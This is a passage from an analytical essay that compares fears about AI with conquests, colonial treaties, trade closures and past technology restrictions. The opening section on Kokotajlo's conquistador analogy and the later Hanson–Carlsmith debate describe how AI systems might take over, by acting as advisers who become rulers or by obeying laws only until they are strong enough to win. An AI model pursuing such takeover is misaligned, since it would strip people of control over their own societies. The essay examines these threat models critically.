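Kokotajlo argued that an AI system could take over the world without being more powerful than everyone else combined. Besides Cortés and Pizarro, he cited Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal from 1507 to 1515.

| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Afonso in the Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | About 500, later 1,000 | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
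| Technical advantage | Steel, horses and guns, all new to the defenders | The same | Better ships and armour, but enemies sometimes had more cannon |
| Disease | Smallpox from 1520 | An epidemic before he arrived | No part |
| Local allies | Most of his army | Incas from the losing side, subject peoples | Important in many battles |
| What he took | An empire | An empire | Strategic ports |

Kokotajlo argues that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region even if it has a tiny share of the region's resources, only somewhat better technology and cunning, little knowledge of the place, and quarrels within its own ranks. An AI would therefore not need miraculous inventions or the power to persuade anyone of anything. He imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and by the end the advisers have become the real rulers.

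Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' main advantage besides technology was experience. The Spanish and Portuguese had spent generations seizing islands and ports, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, while their opponents had never faced anything similar. No AI would have such experience, but Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might serve the same purpose. The conquests offer no evidence that it would, because the Spaniards were not more intelligent than their opponents.

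He also acknowledges that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. Later, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading several histories had not changed his opinion.

Readers objected that disease explained most of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo replied that it had no part in Afonso's victories and helped the other two mainly by spreading chaos. This only partly answers the objection. Afonso's case shows that a small force with better ships can hold ports, but he never tried to rule the states inland. The other two overthrew empires that were both divided and struck by epidemics, so their victories are weak evidence of how a healthy and united society would fare.

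The conquistadors often failed, although Kokotajlo believes they seldom did and therefore denies that he picked unusual successes. Maya fighters drove off a Spanish expedition in Yucatán in 1517, two years before Cortés landed. Pánfilo de Narváez took about 300 men inland from the Florida coast in 1528, and four survived. Hernando de Soto spent three years in what is now the southeastern United States, where he and about half of his 600 men died without conquering anything. The Mapuche in Chile held off Spain for centuries. Afonso failed to take Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513, the year by which Kokotajlo writes that he had completed his plan.

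Restall's point about allies changes the argument more than it weakens it. If Cortés mostly led a native coalition, the conquest is a poor example of 500 men defeating an empire on their own. But the coalition's smallest member ended up ruling all the others. This supports Kokotajlo's picture of AI advisers rather well, since in both cases the danger comes from the newcomer's partners, who are focused on defeating their old rivals.

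The comparison breaks down because the newcomers have different origins. Nobody in Mexico had built the Spaniards or could examine them before they arrived, whereas developers build AI systems, can test them, and can switch off the machines they run on. The Spaniards could also call on ships and recruits from overseas. An AI system today depends on people for electricity and hardware, much as Cortés depended on Tlaxcala for food and shelter in 1520. The Tlaxcalans lost that leverage within about a year, while they were still winning the war.

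### What closure protected in Japan, and what it cost

Between 1633 and 1639 the Tokugawa shogunate, Japan's military government, restricted contact with foreigners. Vaporis translates two of the orders in *Regulating Foreign Relations* (2012). The 1635 order set the death penalty for Japanese who went abroad or came home after living there, and the 1639 order banned Portuguese ships.

The shogunate saw Catholic missionaries and their converts as a threat to its control of the country, and it wanted to stop hostile lords from buying European guns. At least on trade, its policy was reasoned rather than panicked, since Vaporis notes that it expelled the Portuguese only after the Dutch had assured it that they could replace the lost trade. Japanese Christians were killed or forced to give up their faith as a result.

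Japan was never really closed. Arano's *Foreign Relations in Early Modern Japan* describes four "portals" through which it dealt with the Dutch and Chinese, Korea, the Ryukyu kingdom and the Ainu. Korea sent 12 diplomatic missions between 1607 and 1811. The Association for Asian Studies' *Japan and the World, 1450-1770* describes Europeans as marginal to Japan's foreign relations until about 1800.

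Japan could impose these rules because in the 1630s it was not the weaker side. It had large armies with muskets, and the Europeans were far from home and competing with each other. If a Portuguese ship broke the rules, the shogunate could burn it. The policy protected the shogunate's authority and helped secure more than two centuries of peace.

*An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (Bernhofen and Brown, 2005) estimates how much richer Japan would have had to be in 1851–1853 to afford what it could have consumed by trading. The method values Japan's later imports and exports at the prices from before it opened to trade. Suppose Japan trades 10 bales of silk for 10 of cloth, and that before opening, a bale of silk cost 1 and a bale of cloth cost 2. The imports are worth 20 at the old prices and the exports 10, so the gain is at most 10. It may be less, because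 producing extra silk for export can raise its cost.

Using actual prices and trade, Bernhofen and Brown calculated that Japan gained at most 8 to 9 percent of national income from opening to trade. An earlier study had suggested as much as 65 percent, but it used price changes without accounting for how much Japan traded. The lower figure leaves out anything Japan might have learned from foreigners, because Bernhofen and Brown chose years before it began to import foreign production methods. Falling behind in technology probably hurt Japan more than the lost trade did.

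In 1853 an American squadron under Matthew Perry arrived with steam warships that Japan could not match. The shogunate signed a treaty under pressure in 1854 and a commercial treaty in 1858 that left Japan unable to set its own tariffs. Bernhofen and Brown write that the country went from almost no trade to virtually free trade within seven years. The shogunate fell in 1868.

Japan did little to keep up with Western arms during two centuries of restricted foreign contact, although some scholars studied Dutch books. It caught up after it opened to foreign trade. The new government bought machinery, hired foreign experts, sent students abroad and built a modern army and navy. Japan ended foreigners' exemption from its courts in 1899 and regained full control of its tariffs in 1911.

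### Siam's negotiated opening

Siam, now Thailand, opened to Western trade before any Western power attacked it. Its king, Mongkut, had seen Britain defeat China in 1842 and take southern Burma in 1852. When John Bowring, the governor of Hong Kong, came to Bangkok in 1855, Mongkut's government agreed within weeks to most of what he wanted. The Bowring Treaty limited import duties to 3 percent, ended most royal trading monopolies and put British subjects under their own consul instead of Siamese courts.

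Siam soon signed similar treaties with the United States, France and others, so that Britain would not be its only powerful partner. No court could enforce Siam's treaties, but the country had rice to sell and lay between British Burma and French Indochina, and neither empire wanted the other to have it. In 1896 Britain and France agreed that neither would send troops into Siam's central river valley without the other's consent.

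This protected only the centre of Siam. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up its claim to the Lao lands east of the Mekong. It ceded more territory to France in 1904 and 1907 and four Malay states to Britain in 1909. Many of these places had been tributaries that Siam ruled loosely, and their people had no say in the transfers.

Mongkut's son Chulalongkorn used the time to reform the state. He built railways, set up a salaried provincial administration and gradually abolished slavery. Siam never industrialised as Japan did, and it recovered control of its tariffs and courts only in the 1920s and 1930s. But it was the only country in Southeast Asia that no European power colonised.

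### The Treaty of Waitangi

On 6 February 1840, at Waitangi in northern New Zealand, Māori chiefs began signing a treaty with Britain. More than 500 signed in the following months. Many wanted trade, protection from other foreign powers and someone to control unruly British settlers. They also had good reason to feel secure, because the country had roughly 80,000 Māori, many with muskets, and only about 2,000 Europeans.

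In the English text of the treaty, the chiefs gave up sovereignty to the British Crown. The Māori text, which nearly all of them signed, instead gave the Crown *kāwanatanga*, or governorship, and confirmed the chiefs' full authority over their lands, villages and treasures. Both texts gave the Crown the first right to buy Māori land. In practice this left sellers with one lawful buyer, which could pay little and resell to settlers for much more.

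In the years that followed, Māori learned to read, built flour mills, bought ships and supplied food to the new towns. In 1858, tribes in the central North Island chose a king, partly to stop land sales. But immigrants arrived faster than Māori could adapt, disease reduced the Māori population, and by that year settlers outnumbered Māori.

In 1863 British and colonial troops invaded the Māori king's territory in the Waikato. The government then confiscated more than a million hectares there and elsewhere, including land of tribes that had not fought. A new land court turned communal ownership into individual shares, which were easier to buy. By 1939 Māori held about 9 percent of the North Island and 1 percent of the South Island.

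The treaty did not prevent any of this because only the other side's authorities could enforce it. In 1877 the chief justice called it a "simple nullity". In 1975 Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal to hear complaints, and ten years later allowed it to consider acts going back to 1840. Claims have since led to apologies, and to payments and returned land worth a small fraction of what Māori lost. The treaty helped Māori obtain this redress, but only after a century and a half, and because a later majority chose to honour it.

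### From four cases to a thousand settlements

| Society | Leverage it kept | What held the outsiders to their promises | Use of delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlaxcala | Soldiers and shelter, until 1521 | Appeals to a distant king | Kept its own council for some decades | Lost land, people and most privileges |
| Japan | Its own army, in the 1630s | The power to expel them | Little before 1853, a great deal after | Unequal treaties, then recovery |
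| Siam | Rice, and a position between two empires | British and French rivalry | Reformed the state | Independent, but smaller |
| Māori | Numbers and muskets, in 1840 | Almost nothing until 1975 | Adapted quickly, but settlers multiplied faster | Lost most of their land |

The four cases fit two explanations equally well. A weaker society may survive if it keeps something the stronger one needs and has a third party to enforce the bargain. Or this leverage may have made little difference, and the societies that lost their land were those whose land Europeans wanted to live on. Tlaxcala and the Māori faced new diseases and large numbers of settlers who wanted land, and Japan and Siam did not. Four cases chosen because they are well known cannot establish which explanation is right.

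*Pandemic Spikes and Broken Spears* (Diaz-Cayeros, Espinosa-Balbuena and Jha, 2022) offers a better test because it compares 1,093 native settlements in Mexico that all came under Spanish rule. Their average population fell from 2,377 in 1548 to 128 in 1646. By 1790, 36 percent of them had disappeared, but 13 percent were larger than at the start. The paper examines whether what a settlement produced before the conquest helped to explain its fate.

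Some of these societies had made cochineal, a red dye from a domesticated insect. It sold well in Europe, but the insects were so fragile that French and British spies failed to transplant them. Raising them took too much skill and constant care for forced labour on plantations to be practical, so the Spaniards left the work to native producers. Cacao also sold well, but Europeans could grow it in other colonies. They could also seize gold mines and force people to work in them. Few Europeans bought quetzal feathers, which native nobles had prized.

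The researchers compared settlements with similar populations, climates and exposure to disease. Those that had produced cochineal were five times less likely to disappear in any given year, and by 1790 they had 1.7 times as many people. Settlements that had produced gold or cacao lasted about twice as long as others but were no larger by 1790. Those that had supplied quetzal feathers ended up more than 86 percent smaller. The advantage of cochineal held even among settlements in the same province, and where Spaniards chose to live did not explain it.

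This is much stronger evidence that leverage matters, and it fits Jha's earlier finding about Muslim merchants in Indian Ocean ports. It helped to have a skill that the stronger side could neither copy nor take by force. Having something useful, such as gold, was not enough. But cochineal villages may have differed from their neighbours in unrecorded ways, and none of them kept their independence. Their advantage lasted only until chemists made a good substitute for the dye in the late nineteenth century.

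## Alarm about technologies and what restriction cost

Unlike a trading minority or a conquering army, a petrol additive or a laboratory method has no aims and cannot suffer, so restricting one wrongs nobody in the way that an expulsion does. Restriction instead harms the people who would have benefited from the technology. Many of them never learn what they lost, so officials can easily overlook them.

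### How alarm becomes policy

Public alarm often follows an event that people can picture. Engineers had debated the odds of a nuclear meltdown for decades, but Japan shut down its reactors only after a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011 and television showed its buildings exploding. News coverage then keeps the danger in view. Fiction can also keep a danger in view, even without an accident. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, stories such as Michael Crichton's *The Andromeda Strain*, a thriller about a deadly microbe, added to public fear of genetic engineering.

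Some people gain from alarm about a technology. A politician who attacks a feared industry can pose as a protector of children, and researchers who study the danger can win grants. Manufacturers gain from playing down the alarm. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited scientists, media experts and politicians to deny any risk that others linked to their products.

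Officials also expect more blame for a disaster than for a benefit that never arrives. President Ford defended his 1976 vaccination programme by saying he would "rather be ahead of the curve than behind it". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was under less pressure to approve food irradiation, which kills bacteria in meat and spices, because people who caught food poisoning had no reason to blame the agency. Some early studies had found fewer surviving offspring among animals fed irradiated food, and the FDA approved no further uses from the late 1960s until the 1980s, when large reviews found the food safe.

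Fear of blame tends to hasten action on dangers the public knows about but delay action on hidden ones. Hansen and Tickner cite 1987 research on why health agencies often prefer not to confirm a hazard. Once an agency confirms one, the public expects it to act and may ask why it did not act sooner, and the industry may accuse it of spreading hysteria.

A technology can also decline after an alarm for reasons other than the alarm. American power companies were already cutting back on nuclear construction before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which many people think ended it. The companies had postponed 122 of 191 planned reactors by late 1975, and they ordered only 11 between 1975 and 1978. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than the companies had expected.

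### The technopanic thesis

A *technopanic* is public alarm out of proportion to a new technology's likely harm. The technopanic thesis holds that such alarms return with each major invention and usually prove unfounded. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a paper on technophobia in psychology, makes the strong claim that as many people adopt a technology, early concerns turn out to be inflated and then wrong.

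In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) explains why the alarms keep returning. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, and she compared these children to alcoholics. Researchers have since asked nearly the same questions about comic books, television, video games and social media.

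Orben divides the cycle into four stages. A society first becomes worried, usually about children, and blames the new technology for changes that may have many causes. Politicians take up the issue and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have little theory that carries over from earlier technologies, so they start again, asking first whether the technology harms children in general and only later which children it harms and which content is harmful. Their answers come too late to guide policy, and by then attention has moved to a newer technology.

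In the 1950s, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped bring about laws restricting their content. Adolescent aggression remained a problem, and later critics blamed video games and music lyrics for it. A restriction aimed at the wrong cause prevents almost none of the harm, so it isn't worth imposing even if the burden is small.

Calling an alarm a "technopanic" assumes that it is out of proportion. Nobody can know that without first knowing how much harm the technology does, which is usually the point in dispute. A list of past panics does not settle that dispute. By Orben's own account, evidence did not end these worries, and people moved on to the next technology. They may have stopped worrying about the old one because they were used to it, whether or not it did harm. Her examples are also nearly all media that children use. Asbestos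 and leaded petrol were once new technologies, and a list that included them would make early alarm look wiser.

Orben complains that research is too slow to show whether the worries are justified, and cites a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. By the time a technology's harms are plain, society has built so much around it that controlling it is expensive and slow. British plans to keep children off pornography websites, for example, came so late that they would have required databases of highly sensitive personal information. Orben thinks decisions about new technologies may always be gambles, but she considers the precautionary principle an extreme response, partly because it often leaves out a technology's benefits.

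### What Japan's nuclear shutdown cost

By May 2012 every nuclear reactor in Japan had stopped. Two ran again for about a year, but lasting restarts began only in August 2015. Nuclear power had supplied about 30 percent of the country's electricity. Power companies replaced it mainly with imported coal, oil and gas, at an extra cost of about 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65 percent of national output.

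Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, examined how higher electricity prices after the halt affected deaths in 21 large Japanese cities. Each region had a single electricity company, which needed the government's permission to raise prices. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose by 38 percent in the Tokyo region and 29 percent in Kansai, which had both relied heavily on nuclear power, but by only 15 percent in Chugoku, which had hardly used it. Because the increases differed in both size and timing, the researchers could separate their effect from the effects of the season and national events.

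Households cut their electricity use by about 3 percent for each 10 percent rise in price. The response took up to two months because they learned the new price from their bills. They responded more strongly to prices in winter, when most homes in the study depended on electric heating. A day below freezing already raised a city's monthly death rate by about 0.7 percent compared with a mild day. Higher electricity prices made freezing weather deadlier, mainly through heart and circulatory disease, but had no significant effect in other weather.

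To prevent blackouts, the government also ran campaigns that asked regions to cut summer electricity use by as much as 15 percent and advised households to set air conditioners to 28°C or use fans instead. He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, found that these campaigns were deadlier than the price increases. Deaths on very hot days rose more in places with higher reduction targets. They calculate that prices explain only 10 to 30 percent of the fall in electricity use, which may be why Neidell and colleagues found no effect of prices in hot weather.

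| Cause of death | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation from the accident | 130 | Projection of eventual deaths |
| Evacuation | 1,232 | Newspaper count up to March 2015 |
| Higher electricity prices, 21 cities | 1,280 | Neidell and colleagues, 2011–2014 |
| Higher electricity prices, all Japan | Over 4,500 | The same estimate, scaled up |
| Energy-saving campaigns | Nearly 7,710 a year | He and Tanaka |

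The last three figures overlap, so they should not be added. Even without restarting a reactor, the government could have prevented some of the summer deaths by urging elderly people to keep their air conditioning on.

Neidell and colleagues conclude that higher prices killed more people than the accident did. This conclusion depends on the national figure, because the 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities are slightly fewer than the 1,362 from radiation and evacuation combined. Those cities contain 28 percent of Japan's people, and the national figure assumes that everyone else had similar weather and responded to prices in the same way.

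Judging the shutdown against the accident is also a mistake, because the shutdown could only prevent future accidents. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years with three major accidents. At that rate, Japan's 50 or so reactors would have had about a 4 percent chance of a major accident in four years. Given that chance, an accident would have had to kill about 110,000 people for the shutdown to be expected to save more lives than the 4,500 lost because of it.

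Earthquakes make nuclear power in Japan riskier than average, and the accident also drove more than 100,000 people from their homes. But the estimate of 4,500 deaths excludes those from air pollution caused by burning more coal, oil and gas. So a complete shutdown lasting years was probably an overreaction. A pause of some months to inspect the reactors' defences against earthquakes and tsunamis is much easier to justify, and would have avoided much of the harm, because most of the price increases came between 2012 and 2014.

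The researchers themselves became more careful about this. In a summary of their 2019 working paper for the Cato Institute, they suggested that the shutdown had caused "more harm than good". The 2021 article keeps the comparison of deaths but omits that judgment.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists restricted their own work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, before it had harmed anyone. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, joined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the combined DNA might get into living bacteria and endanger laboratory workers. Berg stopped the work because he could not be certain it was safe.

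In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers worldwide to suspend certain experiments, mainly those that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses. Many scientists objected, but Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that everyone observed the pause.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Most of the scientists agreed that the work should resume under strict rules, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in mid-1976. The rules matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The lowest level required only standard laboratory practice, while the highest required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving.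 Some experiments also had to use bacteria so weakened that scientists expected only one in 100 million to survive outside the laboratory.

Some members of the public wanted stronger measures. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) recounts that on the day the NIH issued its rules, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT. The council suspended the riskier experiments for several months, then allowed them in 1977 on the advice of a panel of residents.

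The restrictions made it harder to find out whether they were necessary. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, writes in his memoir that they "paradoxically hobbled" efforts to measure the risks. Government scientists eventually ran a direct test under the strictest containment. They put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1979, and by about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions.

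The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH's advisory committee, estimates in the memoir's foreword that the restrictions delayed research by two or three years at most. He thinks their main fault was that they lacked a clear procedure for revision. The NIH could amend the rules, but without such a procedure a proposal to relax them could look like an attempt to break them.

According to Berg, researchers have since carried out hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health. Distillations, a history of science magazine, reports that in March 1977 he was unsure whether he would call for the pause again. By 2004 he considered it a success, largely because it had won public trust and helped avoid restrictive national laws. But he was judging his own initiative, and nobody can know what laws Congress would have passed without it.

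This pause was easier to maintain than most. The NIH funded most of the American research and could withdraw grants from anyone who broke the rules. Berg doubts that the same approach would work where people disagree about values or have money at stake. The Asilomar meeting also left out biological weapons. The Soviet Union was then starting a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, so the scientists' restraint did not stop some of the most dangerous work.

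### How common are false alarms?

The recombinant DNA rules turned out to guard against a minor danger, so they were a false positive, though one that did fairly little harm. To find out how common such cases are, Hansen and colleagues examined 88 alleged examples of needless regulation and accepted only four as false positives. Hansen and Tickner's chapter classifies all 88 cases.

| Category | Criterion | Cases | Example |
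|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | Evidence of both a hazard and exposure to it | 28 | Acid rain |
| Jury still out | Uncertain or disputed evidence | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | No government action | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics ignored other hazards from the same source | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between risks | Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
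| False positive | Regulation, then high confidence of no harm | 4 | Saccharin |

The US government required warning labels on products containing saccharin, an artificial sweetener, from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that it does not cause bladder cancer in people. The other three false positives were the swine flu programme, the FDA's reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease destroyed much of the harvest. Two of the four were responses to natural diseases. Only the irradiation case involved keeping a technology off the market, which is what critics of precaution usually complain about.

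Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria could hide false positives because they count uncertain risks as real even when nobody has demonstrated any harm. He argued that Hansen and colleagues treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. He said they also took the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the danger from dioxin was real.

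Some entries support Cox. Homocysteine, a substance in the blood associated with heart disease, is listed as a real risk, but large trials have since found that lowering it does not prevent heart attacks. The flavouring monosodium glutamate is also listed as a real risk, although controlled trials have not found consistent reactions to the amounts people normally eat. Classifying a case as a false positive also requires high confidence that there was no harm, while the published criteria set no equivalent threshold for a real risk.

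If all 32 undecided cases proved to be false positives, the total would rise from 4 to 36, or from 5 to 41 percent of the list. Most of the cases came from a few books by critics, so neither figure is an error rate for regulation as a whole. The recombinant DNA rules, which arguably meet the definition, are not among the 88. The review shows that many of the critics' examples are weak, but its list is not enough evidence for Hansen and Tickner to call fear of false positives "misplaced".

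### Leaded petrol: 73 years from warning to ban

In 1921 a General Motors engineer discovered that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark of the US Public Health Service warned that lead from exhausts could endanger people near busy roads. Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923.

In October 1924 five workers died and dozens fell ill at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive. Newspapers called it "loony gas", and New York City and several other places banned it. The manufacturer suspended sales in May 1925 while a government committee investigated.

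The committee examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers, over several months. It found no clear case of lead poisoning from the fuel and concluded in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban. It warned that harm might appear with longer or wider use, and recommended further study. Sales resumed, and for about forty years the industry paid for most of the research.

Sudden deaths in factories had alarmed the public, but safer working methods could prevent those. Lead poisoning from exhausts would be slower and harder to notice. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that it would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government realised what was happening. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans were carrying about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies.

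The United States began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in January 1996, 73 years after Clark's warning. Americans' average blood lead level fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, largely because of the change in petrol. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. In a 2022 study, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated that childhood lead exposure, mostly from petrol, had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 each.

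Officials in 1926 could not have known these figures, but they knew that lead builds up in the body and that a national market would expose almost everyone. General Motors' own researchers had shown that adding alcohol to petrol also prevented knocking. Alcohol cost more, so a ban on leaded petrol would have made fuel more expensive, but it would not have stopped people from driving. With so many people at risk, even a modest chance of slow poisoning justified keeping sales suspended until independent scientists had studied leaded petrol for longer.

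### Why the ozone treaty gets little credit

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy part of the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays within about five years. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, shortly before measurements confirmed that chlorine from CFCs was causing the loss.

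At first, the treaty required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century, and it called for regular reviews of the science. As evidence accumulated and substitutes improved, governments decided to end production in industrial countries by 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received financial help. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. DuPont, the largest producer, had long resisted regulation, but it could profit from selling the substitutes.

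An international scientific assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Most people will never notice this benefit, because the treaty mainly prevented harm. The ozone layer is one of Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases because a 1994 book called the danger exaggerated, two years before industrial countries were due to stop making CFCs.

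Researchers could compare vaccinated and unvaccinated Americans to assess the swine flu programme, but they have no such comparison for CFC regulation, so they rely on computer models. A NASA-led study in 2009 estimated that two thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065 without regulation. It assumed that CFC production would have grown by 3 percent a year, although some consumers and governments had turned against CFCs before the treaty. The treaty itself therefore probably prevented less than the study suggests.

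Better evidence came from a breach of the rules. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal production. Some manufacturers evidently still wanted to use the gas decades after the treaty, so keeping emissions down depended partly on enforcement.

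The treaty also slowed global warming, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Many of the gases that replaced them cause warming too, though generally less, and in 2016 governments amended the treaty to reduce those as well.

### What the better restrictions had in common

| Decision | Was the danger real? | What people could use instead | How the policy changed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
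| Pausing and regulating recombinant DNA work, 1974 | Only minor | Other experiments | Rules relaxed within about eight years | Research delayed by up to three years |
| Withholding approval for food irradiation, 1960s | Not for consumers | Better hygiene | Approvals resumed in the 1980s | Some avoidable food poisoning |
| Allowing leaded petrol, 1926 | Yes | Petrol with alcohol | Little until the 1970s | Decades of lead poisoning |
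| Phasing out CFCs, 1987 | Yes | Substitute gases | Regular reviews, then stricter limits | Switching to new chemicals and equipment |
| Shutting Japan's reactors, 2011–2012 | Yes | Fossil fuels, less heating and cooling | Slow restarts from 2015 | Probably thousands of deaths |

The harm a restriction did depended more on what people could do without the technology than on whether the danger was real. The recombinant DNA rules did little harm, even though the danger was minor, largely because biologists could do other experiments. Manufacturers could likewise fill refrigerators with other gases. Nuclear accidents are a real danger, but Japan's shutdown of its reactors probably killed thousands of people, largely because households had to pay more for electricity or use less of it in dangerous weather. Officials can often judge in advance how people will manage without a technology, even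 when scientists still disagree about the danger.

A good substitute also makes a restriction easier to enforce, since companies have less reason to resist or cheat. This makes it hard to separate the effect of substitutes from that of enforcement in these cases. Five well-known cases cannot show how much each feature matters. Restricting a technology that has no good substitute may still be right if the danger is large enough.

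Regular review allowed governments to tighten the limits on CFCs and the NIH to relax its rules. A regulator can also say early what would end a restriction, as Italy's did within two weeks of blocking ChatGPT in 2023. But review works only if someone is still collecting evidence. The NIH learned more about the danger by allowing the mouse virus experiment under strict containment, whereas the American government let leaded petrol back on sale and left most of the research to the companies selling it.

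## The argument that fear of AI repeats old prejudice, and the replies

AI systems differ from both the minorities and the technologies that people feared in the past. They pursue goals that people set, but often in ways nobody intended. Whether the history of prejudice is a good guide to AI depends on how these systems are likely to behave, and writers on the subject disagree about that.

### Hanson's charge of othering

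Robin Hanson made the comparison with prejudice in his 2023 Quillette essay, which opposed a petition for a six-month pause in AI research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied in January 2024 and first set out the argument roughly as follows:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to kill people, overthrow governments and seize property, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless.
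2. Neither belief is true.
3. The extra fear is therefore arbitrary partiality toward one's own group.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Hanson supports that premise partly by arguing that AIs will resemble people. He says companies will design them to fill jobs made for humans, so they will have to think and act roughly as humans do. He also says the companies and their customers will choose the AIs' values, test them in unusual situations and bear most of the losses from mistakes. Where outsiders might suffer more than the company, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

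Hanson expects AIs to be restrained by the same incentives that restrain people, even if the AIs are not kind. Working adults could, in principle, kill all the retired people and take their property. He thinks they refrain mainly because they fear punishment and disgrace, and because one such seizure would make it easier for others to do the same to them.

One of Carlsmith's objections is that a group without any conscience could obey the law for centuries but would stop once it became strong enough to expect success. If the group would gain 10 by seizing others' property and lose 90 if the attempt failed, for example, the attempt is worth making only if the chance of failure is below 10 percent. Laws that protect people from violence may therefore not restrain AIs that hold most of the power. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson moves too quickly from AIs being trained to fit into the human economy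 to their having humanlike values. An AI could do its job well without having such values, just as a careful embezzler can be an excellent employee.

Hanson's best answer is that no single AI, or alliance of AIs, will hold that much power. He expects fast but mostly gradual progress, with many organisations supplying AIs of similar ability. Clever people have never united against everyone else, since they have little in common besides being clever, and AIs may be just as divided. If so, any AI that tried to seize power would face opposition from other AIs as well as people, and its chance of failure would stay high. The disagreement about prejudice is therefore partly about how evenly AI progress will be spread.

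### When wariness is not prejudice

Carlsmith's main reply is that some differences justify fear. If a man enjoys killing, his neighbours are not bigots for wanting to keep him out of power. Carlsmith adds that the people most alarmed about AI, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide shutdown of AI research, worry about what AIs would do and value. They generally have no objection to minds made of silicon and are willing to care about AIs' welfare.

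Persecutors, however, have also justified their fear by pointing to their victims' supposed conduct. The mobs that attacked Jews in 1881 believed that Jews had killed the tsar. Expecting a group to do harm is therefore a defence against the charge of prejudice only if the expectation rests on more than group membership. In 2023 there was little direct evidence of how advanced AI would behave, and Hanson could fairly say that fears were expanding to fill the gap.

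Hanson also supports the second premise by arguing that future humans will be stranger than people assume. Human values have changed enormously, in his view mostly through competition and chance, and they would keep changing without AI. Carlsmith accepts this for the sake of argument, but replies that if our descendants would make a world we would find worthless even after careful thought, we have a reason to worry about them as well, rather than a new reason to be calm about AI.

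Hanson replies that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values to match theirs. Carlsmith answers that nearly everyone is glad to have been created with their own values, and that even beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be. He prefers to ask whether the Greeks would approve of us if they understood our reasons. Aristotle, who defended slavery, might come to agree that it was wrong. But Hanson cannot appeal to the Greeks' approval in this way, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with the change in values.

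Carlsmith still finds something troubling in one generation trying to control the values of whatever comes after it. His reply shows that people can fear AI without prejudice, but not how much control that fear would justify.

### What the origin of a fear can show

Stephen Cave attributes the fear to an older belief that the more intelligent have a right to rule. By his account, Europeans valued piety above mental ability for most of the Christian era, and rulers claimed their thrones by birth or divine right. The belief became important in the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted an alternative to hereditary power and colonisers wanted a justification for conquest.

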